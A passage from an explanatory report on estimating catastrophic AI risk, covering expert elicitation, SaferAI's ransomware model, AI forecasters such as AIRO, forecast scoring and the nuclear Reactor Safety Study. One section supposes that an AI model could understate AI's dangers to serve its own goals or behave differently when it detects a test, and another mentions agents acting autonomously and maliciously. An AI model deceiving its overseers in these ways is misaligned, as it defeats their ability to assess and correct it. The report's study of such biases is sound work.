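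Roger Cooke and colleagues proposed another approach, now known as the classical model, in the 1980s. Experts answer the questions of interest along with calibration questions, whose answers are unknown to them but which the analysts know or will soon learn. For each question, the experts usually give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The first and last values form a 90% range.

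On ten calibration questions, a good expert should miss about one true value with these ranges. Colson and Cooke calculate that such an expert has a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The model uses a probability like these as the expert's accuracy score and multiplies it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

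Suppose three experts have accuracy scores of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying the two scores gives combined scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.003, so the first expert gets about 83% of the weight and the second 17%. The third gets almost none, despite giving the narrowest ranges, because those ranges are wrong so often. In practice, the model also sets a minimum accuracy score and gives no weight to anyone below it.

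Performance weights have an unfair advantage if analysts test them on the questions used to set them. On such a test, they beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, according to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Cooke and colleagues ran a fairer test on their 49 studies by setting the weights with about 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would have a less than one in five million chance of occurring.

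However, performance weights did better because they gave more information, despite a lower average accuracy score (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights). This trade-off is often worthwhile because a very wide range is of little use. It is less attractive for catastrophic risks, where a narrower range might leave out the extreme losses that matter most.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They repeatedly shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts with no lasting differences in skill. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Luck alone would have produced two or three such studies. The differences in skill are therefore real, but a short test may not identify the best experts. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration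 questions, seven experts could each receive anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used.

Cooke has spent decades developing this model, but specialists still disagree about the merits of weighting experts by performance, as Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Weighting by performance also takes more work, since someone has to find good calibration questions.

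For AI risk, the test questions might concern an insurer's unpublished ransomware claims or the results of a private trial in which hackers used AI. The answers would show which experts understand present attacks and know the limits of their knowledge, but they may not show who can judge the effects of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. SaferAI gave its nine experts equal weight. If they resembled those in Cooke's studies, only two or three would have passed the accuracy test, and nobody knows which.

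### Nine experts and fifty questions

SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Nine is a reasonable number for this kind of exercise, but experts who accept may differ from those who decline, for instance by being more worried about AI. The experts estimated each of the ransomware scenario's ten factors at five levels of AI ability, which made 50 estimates, each with four numbers and a written explanation. They worked alone, met for an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then went through the estimates again. This process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for a single scenario, even though Murray and colleagues skipped any step that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

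As the AI tasks became harder, the experts' wide disagreement about quantities grew, while their smaller disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If an attack step has a 60% chance of success without AI, an expert can't predict that AI will triple that chance, but can predict that it will triple the number of gangs. The quantities also depend more on criminals' decisions, which Colson and Cooke would expect experts to be worst at predicting.

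A few answers were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for one factor at all five levels of AI ability. These might have been sincere opinions, but Murray and colleagues suspect that some experts didn't use all the information they had.

The modellers also checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some of the outliers seem to have been overconfident. But this check compares the experts only with one another, and the whole group could have been wrong.

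Anchoring may also have affected the results. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until after the first round, but SaferAI's experts had baseline figures from the start. This is hard to avoid in a study of uplift, since experts need a baseline to estimate an increase. SaferAI could test for anchoring by giving different experts different plausible baselines. If the estimates shifted with the baseline more than the experts' reasoning could justify, the baseline would be acting as an anchor.

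### Narrow questions or one broad question

The experts could have estimated the total damage directly instead of answering the 50 questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* took this approach to epidemics. After SaferAI presented its method online, a commenter named Fabien argued that direct questions would probably give better estimates for cyberattacks too. He suggested showing experts a new AI system, telling them everything it can do and asking for the median annual risk.

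Fabien mainly argued that a fixed formula leaves out considerations that could each change the answer enormously. SaferAI's models omit the reactions of attackers and defenders, for example. Governments may also step in if losses mount, and AI could make entirely new attacks possible or help companies find flaws in their own software before criminals do. An expert who estimates the total can take all of this into account, at least roughly. Fabien thought nuclear power was a poor precedent because reactor models contribute much more to the answer than multiplying a few guesses about criminals does.

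SaferAI's modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on them more readily. Fabien considered agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement.

Suppose two experts accept the figures behind the $129.6 million a year in the earlier worked example. One thinks better defences will halve the success rate after six months, reducing the total to $97.2 million. The other thinks the profits will double the number of gangs after six months, raising it to $194.4 million. If the narrow questions are about conditions at the start of the year, the experts will give identical answers, and the model won't capture the twofold difference between their forecasts.

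The modellers countered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios. Narrow questions make it easier for everyone to picture the same attack, so any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. The answers also show where the risk comes from. Two experts could both predict $130 million in damage, one from many attacks that each do little harm and the other from a few very damaging ones, and these would need different defences. But the modellers admitted that it might be useful for experts to imagine different futures, since averaging their estimates could cover more possibilities, and they had no good answer to this.

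The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites O'Hagan (1988), Wright and colleagues (1994) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996) as evidence for breaking questions into parts. These studies are old and may not apply to AI risk. Even if they do, better estimates of the parts won't correct a model that leaves out something important.

An experiment could settle much of this. Organisers could randomly divide several dozen security specialists into three groups and give them all the same description of an AI system. The first group would estimate total losses for, say, 30 combinations of industry and type of attack. The second would answer narrow questions, and the organisers would combine the answers into a total with a formula. The third would answer the same narrow questions, see the resulting total and then could adjust it. A year later, the organisers would compare the three sets of estimates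 with insurers' records. They would need many outcomes because any of the methods could get a single one right by luck.

If the third group did best, SaferAI could keep its detailed model and let experts correct the total. The modellers want to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to find unrealistic parts of their models, but they have lacked the time and the money to pay experts. An experiment of this length could not show which method is better for disasters that happen once a century.

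### AI systems as estimators

SaferAI had Claude play five imaginary specialists for most of its scenarios, because AI systems can answer thousands of questions, which would tire human experts. The modellers used only one round because a second round with the combined answers made little difference in early tests. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, which both Claude and the human experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%, and these gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If Claude's figures for the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack were each half the experts' figures, its total would be an eighth of theirs. This helps explain why Claude's estimate of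 the total risk was far lower even though it agreed closely with the experts on many questions.

The five specialists Claude role-played also disagreed less than the nine real ones. All five answers came from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Playing a role can change which considerations Claude mentions without giving it different knowledge.

In some cases, Claude estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This contradicted its instructions, under which an AI system that could solve the harder task could solve the easier one too. The human experts' estimates of total risk always rose with difficulty, but the experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising estimates. Claude's inconsistent estimates may also reflect mistakes in how the tasks were ordered by difficulty.

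Murray and colleagues compared Claude's estimates with the experts', not with data on real attacks, so the comparison doesn't show which estimates were more accurate. Either Claude's could have been too low or the experts' too high.

### AIRO

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts made entirely by AI systems. Every week, several models search the web and submit probabilities with a short explanation and their main sources. The dashboard shows the unweighted median. According to the launch announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The institute chose them for their high scores on an index of general ability, taking one model from each family.

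AIRO uses direct questions and defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares its forecasts from September 10, 2026, with median-type summaries of forecasts by the institute's panel of human experts, who answered similar questions a few months earlier.

| Event | AIRO | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
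| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI systems gave higher estimates than the humans here, but Claude gave lower ones for ransomware. AI estimators therefore don't seem to have a consistent bias that an analyst could simply correct.

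The four forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their median is the average of the middle two, so it would still have been 6% if Opus 5 had forecast 0.1%. Using the median protects the dashboard from one model's mistake, but it also hides an outlying forecast that might be right.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI progress. Each model predicts the best score on the ability index in six months' time, then estimates the risk if progress is faster than predicted. Across the group, forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed a score that it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. Human experts could answer such questions too, but asking them every week would be impractical.

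The institute's evidence that AI forecasts deserve some trust comes from ForecastBench, which tests forecasts of future events. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. However, the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for the difference in questions. It cautions that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

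In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the humans had mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) gives some support to its suspicion about copying. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that by August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had demonstrably beaten the market price they were given. This counts against both sides' claims to special skill on these questions.

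The bigger problem for AIRO is that these results cover other systems and other questions. The leaders in July came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, none of whose systems is among AIRO's first four. ForecastBench questions also resolve soon enough to score, and many have a market price or a long series of data. There is no reliable market price or past rate for the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Good performance on ForecastBench shows that a system has the useful ability to find and weigh evidence, but it can't show that the 6% is right.

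### Can AI systems judge their own risks?

AI systems might be biased about the dangers of AI. Developers train their models to answer questions about AI in particular ways, and a company could make its model more reassuring without meaning to. A model with goals of its own might also have a reason to understate the risk. All four of AIRO's first models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so taking the median would not remove a bias that both companies' models shared. The human experts have interests too, since many of them build AI, sell security or work to prevent disasters.

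The forecasts may also be less independent than they look. AIRO's models search the web, where they can find the human panel's estimates and AIRO's own earlier results. Next year's AI and human forecasts could agree because the models drew on the human estimates.

These biases are easier to test for in AI systems than in people. Researchers could describe the same imaginary AI system many times, changing only the developer's name, and see whether a model gives lower risk estimates for its own company's products. They could ask separately for the chance that a disaster happens and the chance that it doesn't, and check that the two add up to 100%. They could also put hundreds of calibration questions to each model and weight the models by accuracy, as the classical model does with people. The questions would need answers that became known only after the models were trained and were not yet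 online. A model could still behave differently if it recognised that it was being tested, so the results would be most convincing for models that have no reason to deceive.

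## How can anyone tell whether the estimates are right?

Nobody can judge a probability from a single outcome. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast may still have been a good one. But over many days with a 30% forecast, it should rain about 30% of the time. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Forecasters can measure it well for rain and fairly well for common crimes, but hardly at all for the AI disasters that people worry about most.

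### Scoring forecasts

The simplest tool is a reliability table, which groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares each group with what happened. If an analyst estimates the chance that each of 400 attempted break-ins to computer systems will succeed, the table compares the estimates in each group with the share of those attempts that succeeded.

| Stated chance of success | Attempts | Successes | Observed frequency |
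|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| 20% | 100 | 24 | 24% |
| 50% | 60 | 29 | 48% |
| 80% | 40 | 27 | 68% |

Luck could explain the small differences in the middle rows, but the differences in the outer rows are larger. If the true chance in the first row were 5%, there would be about 10 successes, and 18 or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The analyst is overconfident, because break-ins rated "unlikely" succeed too often and those rated "likely" don't succeed often enough.

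Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Of the 400 attempts, 98 succeeded, so an analyst who gave every attempt a 24.5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell an easy target from a hard one. Scoring rules penalise both this failing and poor calibration.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 1 if the event happens, but an infinite logarithmic score.

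Forecasters get the best average result under both rules by stating what they really believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, then

average Brier score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the penalty for a wrong forecast, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. The second term is the same for every forecaster.

### Why rare catastrophes defeat the scores

If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, a forecaster who estimates 0.1% has underestimated the danger tenfold. But that forecaster's expected Brier score, which measures squared error, is only (0.001 − 0.01)², or 0.000081, worse than that of a forecaster who estimates 1%.

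| | Forecast of 1% | Forecast of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score in a year without a disaster | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier score in a year with a disaster | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Average Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 |
| Logarithmic score in a year without a disaster | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Logarithmic score in a year with a disaster | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The two forecasters' average Brier scores differ by less than 1%. Their average logarithmic scores differ more, with the forecaster who underestimated the danger scoring 25% worse. But those averages include the rare years with a disaster. In the other 99 years out of 100, the forecaster who underestimated the danger gets the better score under both rules.

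Ten more years without a disaster would do little to show whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the risk is 1%, and 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, if it is 0.1%. Ten such years therefore multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by 0.904/0.990, or about 0.91. A government that first thought the two estimates equally likely to be right would still give the higher one a 48% chance. It would need about 330 years without a disaster to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1. A single disaster would multiply the odds in favour of the higher estimate by ten, but the government wanted the estimate in order to prevent that disaster.

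The rule of three estimates how high a risk can be ruled out by a record with no events. If an event has probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero events in *n* trials therefore rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, ruling out a yearly risk above 1% takes about 300 years without an event, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

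Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, because even fifty years without a human-caused epidemic would only rule out yearly risks above about 6%, four times the 1.5% that the median biosecurity expert gave for a world with highly capable AI. People would also have to agree that no such epidemic had occurred, and they still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory. The years aren't identical trials either, since each one brings more capable AI systems and different defences, so the absence of an epidemic in 2026 would be weak evidence about the risk in 2030.

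Forecasters can partly make up for the shortage of disasters by pooling many different unlikely events. If someone assigns 1% to each of 1,000 unrelated questions, about ten of the events should happen if the estimates are right, but only about one if the true chances average 0.1%. That difference is large enough to show whether the person can tell 1% from 0.1% in general, but it would not show that the skill carries over to AI, where no one has any practice.

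### Checking the parts

Researchers can test the many estimates of common events in a risk model even when they can't test its estimate of the total risk. In SaferAI's ransomware model, an attempt has a 6.4% chance of success without AI and about an 11% chance with the best AI of late 2025. Out of 2,000 attempts, about 128 would succeed at the first rate and about 220 at the second. Chance would typically move either number by only 11 to 14, so a good record of that many attempts would show which estimate was closer. Such a record is hard to get because victims rarely notice attempts that fail.

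Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual steps with controlled trials. Developers already run uplift studies, in which they give novice hackers unrestricted use of a model and measure how much better they do on a challenge. Modellers could write down an estimate of the improvement before seeing the result. But detecting small improvements requires large trials. If AI raises the chance of completing a step from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

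Even if the estimate for every step were correct, the links between steps and the number of people who choose to attack would still be untested. A model that is accurate about $800,000 ransomware attacks could also be badly wrong about an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, because the attackers, defences and government responses would be different.

### Past incidents and near misses

Backtesting means running a model on past conditions and comparing its results with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against decades of flood records. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk modellers have no comparable records, because the catastrophes they model haven't occurred and even the data on ordinary cyberattacks are poor. Without such a test, modellers can't show that a model is valid, but waiting for disasters to test it against would defeat its purpose.

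Some backtesting should still be possible for cybercrime. SaferAI's curves convert a benchmark score into a level of damage, so analysts could enter the best score from each of the past few years and see whether the predicted damage rises at the same rate as insurers' losses. Murray and colleagues argue that allowing this kind of comparison is a major advantage of numbers. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly records show no change, something in the model is wrong, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

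The fairest test uses predictions that the modellers publish beforehand and cannot change, because people who make estimates after the fact already know roughly what happened. Even then, the results are hard to interpret, because the models estimate the difference between a world with AI and one without it, and records show only what actually happened. If ransomware losses stay flat, AI may have made no difference, or better defences may have cancelled out its effect. A tenfold rise would probably still show in the records, but the 2.5-fold rise in SaferAI's ransomware figures might not.

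Near misses are more common than disasters and can help estimate their frequency:

disasters per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

If there are five near misses a year and each had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in disaster, the risk is about 10% a year. Analysts can count the near misses, but they have to judge the chance that each would have ended in disaster. That is still easier than guessing the yearly risk from nothing, because they can think about how a particular incident could have got worse. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) mentions recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, which could plausibly be counted as near misses. However, Jackson and colleagues found that AI near misses are badly documented, and the count could rise only because companies had begun to report more of them.

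### Agreement and consistency

Another option is to build several models on different assumptions and compare them. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop broadly agreed that the field should do this. If their results are similar, that is some reason for confidence, and if not, the differences show which assumptions matter most. Two models might give very different dollar figures but rank three safeguards in the same order, which would be enough for a company deciding what to buy first.

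Jackson and colleagues compare this to weather forecasting, where researchers combine models and give more weight to those with better records. But weather forecasters learn every day which model did best, while AI risk modellers have no such record to base the weights on. Agreement between models also proves little if they share experts, benchmarks or assumptions. For example, five models that all leave out defenders' responses could agree closely and all be wrong.

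Modellers can also test a single model for internal consistency. They can vary each input to see how much the estimate changes, since an error in an input that barely affects the estimate does little harm, and they can check whether the same factors still matter most when different experts supply the numbers.

SaferAI ran several consistency tests on its AI estimator. Given written descriptions of hacking puzzles, the estimator could partly predict how long people had taken to solve them. It gave attackers a better chance of success when they were more skilled and a worse one when defences were stronger. When SaferAI used two different benchmarks to describe the same AI systems, the estimates of uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. An estimator that failed these tests would deserve no trust, but one that halved every true figure could pass them all. SaferAI also compared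 the estimator with two groups of human experts. It closely matched only one group, so the two groups disagreed and at most one of them can have been right.

### Three planted errors

Murray and colleagues also tested their review process. They took twelve probabilities from a ransomware scenario without AI, changed three of them, rewrote the explanations to match, and gave all twelve to a cybersecurity expert. They warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values but didn't say how many or where.

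| Step in the attack | Original estimate | Planted estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' code on the victim's machines | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three false figures, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cybersecurity. That conclusion is generous for a test with one reviewer and three errors. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many of the nine genuine figures he would have challenged, because a reviewer who objected to six of the twelve figures at random would catch all three false ones 9% of the time.

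Two of the objections were also mild. Together, the first two planted errors raise the chance of completing both steps from 35% to 76.5%, which would more than double the estimated damage. A reviewer who calls such figures "a little high" has noticed the direction of the error but not how much it matters. The warning had also made him more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be.

The test provides evidence that an expert can recognise implausible figures for ordinary ransomware, which security specialists see all the time, but not for the estimates of AI's effect, because all twelve figures described attacks without AI. A useful next experiment would be to plant errors in those estimates, with more reviewers and without warning them. If experts couldn't tell the real estimates from the false ones, the real ones would contain very little information.

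### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to find out whose long-range forecasts deserve trust. Its 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in fields such as AI and biology. They forecast dozens of events, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. The events included catastrophes, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

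The table gives the median forecasts. The figures for all causes are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts in the last two rows are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
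| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else, with estimates that differed by a factor of nearly six for catastrophe and eight for extinction. The organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, but after four months neither group had moved the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is easier to explain if people were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades, than if they were carefully weighing evidence. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future.

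The composition of the groups may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore may not represent their fields. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

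Since nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Understanding other people's views may be a sign of good judgement, but it could also come from staying close to the crowd, which might be wrong.

By 2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about AI's results on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), QuALITY (understanding long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for the world's best school students). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual results.

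| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by much more. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together favors the experts by about 65 to 1. All four results stemmed from unexpectedly rapid progress in language models, so they aren't independent, and the ratio is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

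The experts' advantage also disappeared in climate technology, where they again expected faster progress than the superforecasters but were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. People who generally expect technology to advance quickly will seem better at forecasting AI and worse at forecasting carbon capture, without necessarily understanding either field better than others do.

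Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Each group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical member's, which is a good reason to use panels to estimate AI risk.

Forecasters' near-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a regulator can't settle the dispute by listening to whoever has the better record. The evidence is limited, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, which would weaken any real correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AI with general human-level ability exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

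Accurate forecasts of AI's progress may not settle the argument about its danger. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, but this was still only a third of the experts' 3%.

In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI to find the source of the disagreement. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but they expected one of the best they found to close only about a twentieth of the gap. The two groups mostly agreed about the next few years, so events in those years can't show which group is right.

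### Public estimates of doom

Public figures disagree even more in their estimates of p(doom), researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. According to Scribner, Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anyone giving such a figure was "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls every estimate a wild guess, but he thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

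These figures are hard to compare because "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control, and some of the estimates have no date. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported a more specific claim by Evan Hubinger, whose estimate covered the next decade. A 10% chance over ten years would be about 1% a year if the risk were constant. The AI systems behind the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, AIRO, gave only a 0.01% chance that AI would kill even a tenth of humanity in the next 12 months. But Hubinger could expect almost all of the danger to come late in the decade, so a first year without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against his estimate.

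*Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) calls such statements wildly irresponsible. Gold, a software engineer, thinks that when a senior scientist says "10%", the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists could estimate the danger of Covid-19 from earlier outbreaks and known biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people about them, but thinks they can do so without a made-up probability.

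SaferAI's point about the hidden probabilities in capability thresholds also applies to verbal warnings, since two people can agree that AI poses "serious risks" when one means 0.1% and the other 50%. In their cyber paper, Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain numbers because doing so lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Gold partly agrees, accepting that private probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. And "greater than 10%" isn't very precise, so someone could reasonably believe it without being able to choose between 15% and 40%.

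But Gold is right about how such numbers come across, and there is evidence that people's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey connected with the tournament, members of the public gave a median of 5% for the chance of human extinction when asked for a percentage. When people were asked for odds and given examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. Specialists have usually thought about the question before, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but no one has measured it. The tournament's 2.13% and AIRO's 0.47% look far more exact than answers of this kind can be, so it would be more honest to report them as "about 2%" and "about 0.5%".

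The answers also vary with knowledge of the subject. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gold's objection is weaker against a risk model. A critic of Hubinger's figure can examine only Hubinger's judgement. SaferAI's models also depend on judgement, but a critic can dispute the estimated number of gangs without rejecting the rest, and a trial could show that one of the steps is wrong. A probability of extinction from AI would be easier to criticise if it came with a similar list of steps, even if every number were still a guess.

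### The Reactor Safety Study

Supporters of quantitative estimates often cite nuclear power, where engineers faced the same difficulty. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. No commercial reactor in the country had melted down, so the study's engineers had to estimate the chance of something that had not happened.

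The engineers used two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. Jackson and colleagues describe the study as the first large-scale use of either to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. An event tree starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The engineers had failure rates for many of these parts and combined them into a probability for each accident.

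The study examined two reactors in detail and estimated that a core would melt about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. Its summary estimated that a hundred reactors together had a one in a million chance each year of an accident killing 1,000 people or more, and compared this with the chance of a meteorite doing the same. The study's graphs put the uncertainty in such probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

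Critics attacked the study, and the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In its 1978 report, the group praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more, but it found some of the data weak, the reasoning hard to follow and the treatment of failures with a common cause inadequate. It couldn't say whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the stated uncertainties were "greatly understated". In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

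Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, though little radiation reached the public. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. If the study's rate had been right for all of them, the chance of a meltdown in that time would have been about 2%.

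The Three Mile Island accident was evidence against the study's numerical estimate, but it supported the study's analysis of what caused the risk. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, while the study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more. The accident involved both a small leak and human error. Regulators took the method much more seriously afterwards, and it later became a routine part of nuclear safety.

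Analysts then turned to near misses. In 1982, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a review of about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979, in which they identified 169 events that could have led to severe damage. From how close they judged each event had come to causing such damage, they estimated a severe damage rate between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, at least 30 times the Reactor Safety Study's figure. The nuclear industry objected that this was far too high.

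Later experience suggests that the near-miss estimate was too high for the reactors that followed. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without a meltdown. At the estimated rates, there would have been between 8 and 20. Engineers improved the plants after the accident, partly in response to such studies, so the estimate may have been more accurate for the 1970s. The same record can't confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, because by the rule of three, 4,500 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,500.

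The worldwide record is less favourable to the study. By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years, or one in 2,900 if each of the three meltdowns at Fukushima counts separately. These rates are four to seven times the study's estimate. The comparison is a little unfair, since Chernobyl had a very different design from the two American reactors in the study. But Fukushima illustrates one of the Lewis group's criticisms, because a single tsunami disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

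### How far the analogy holds

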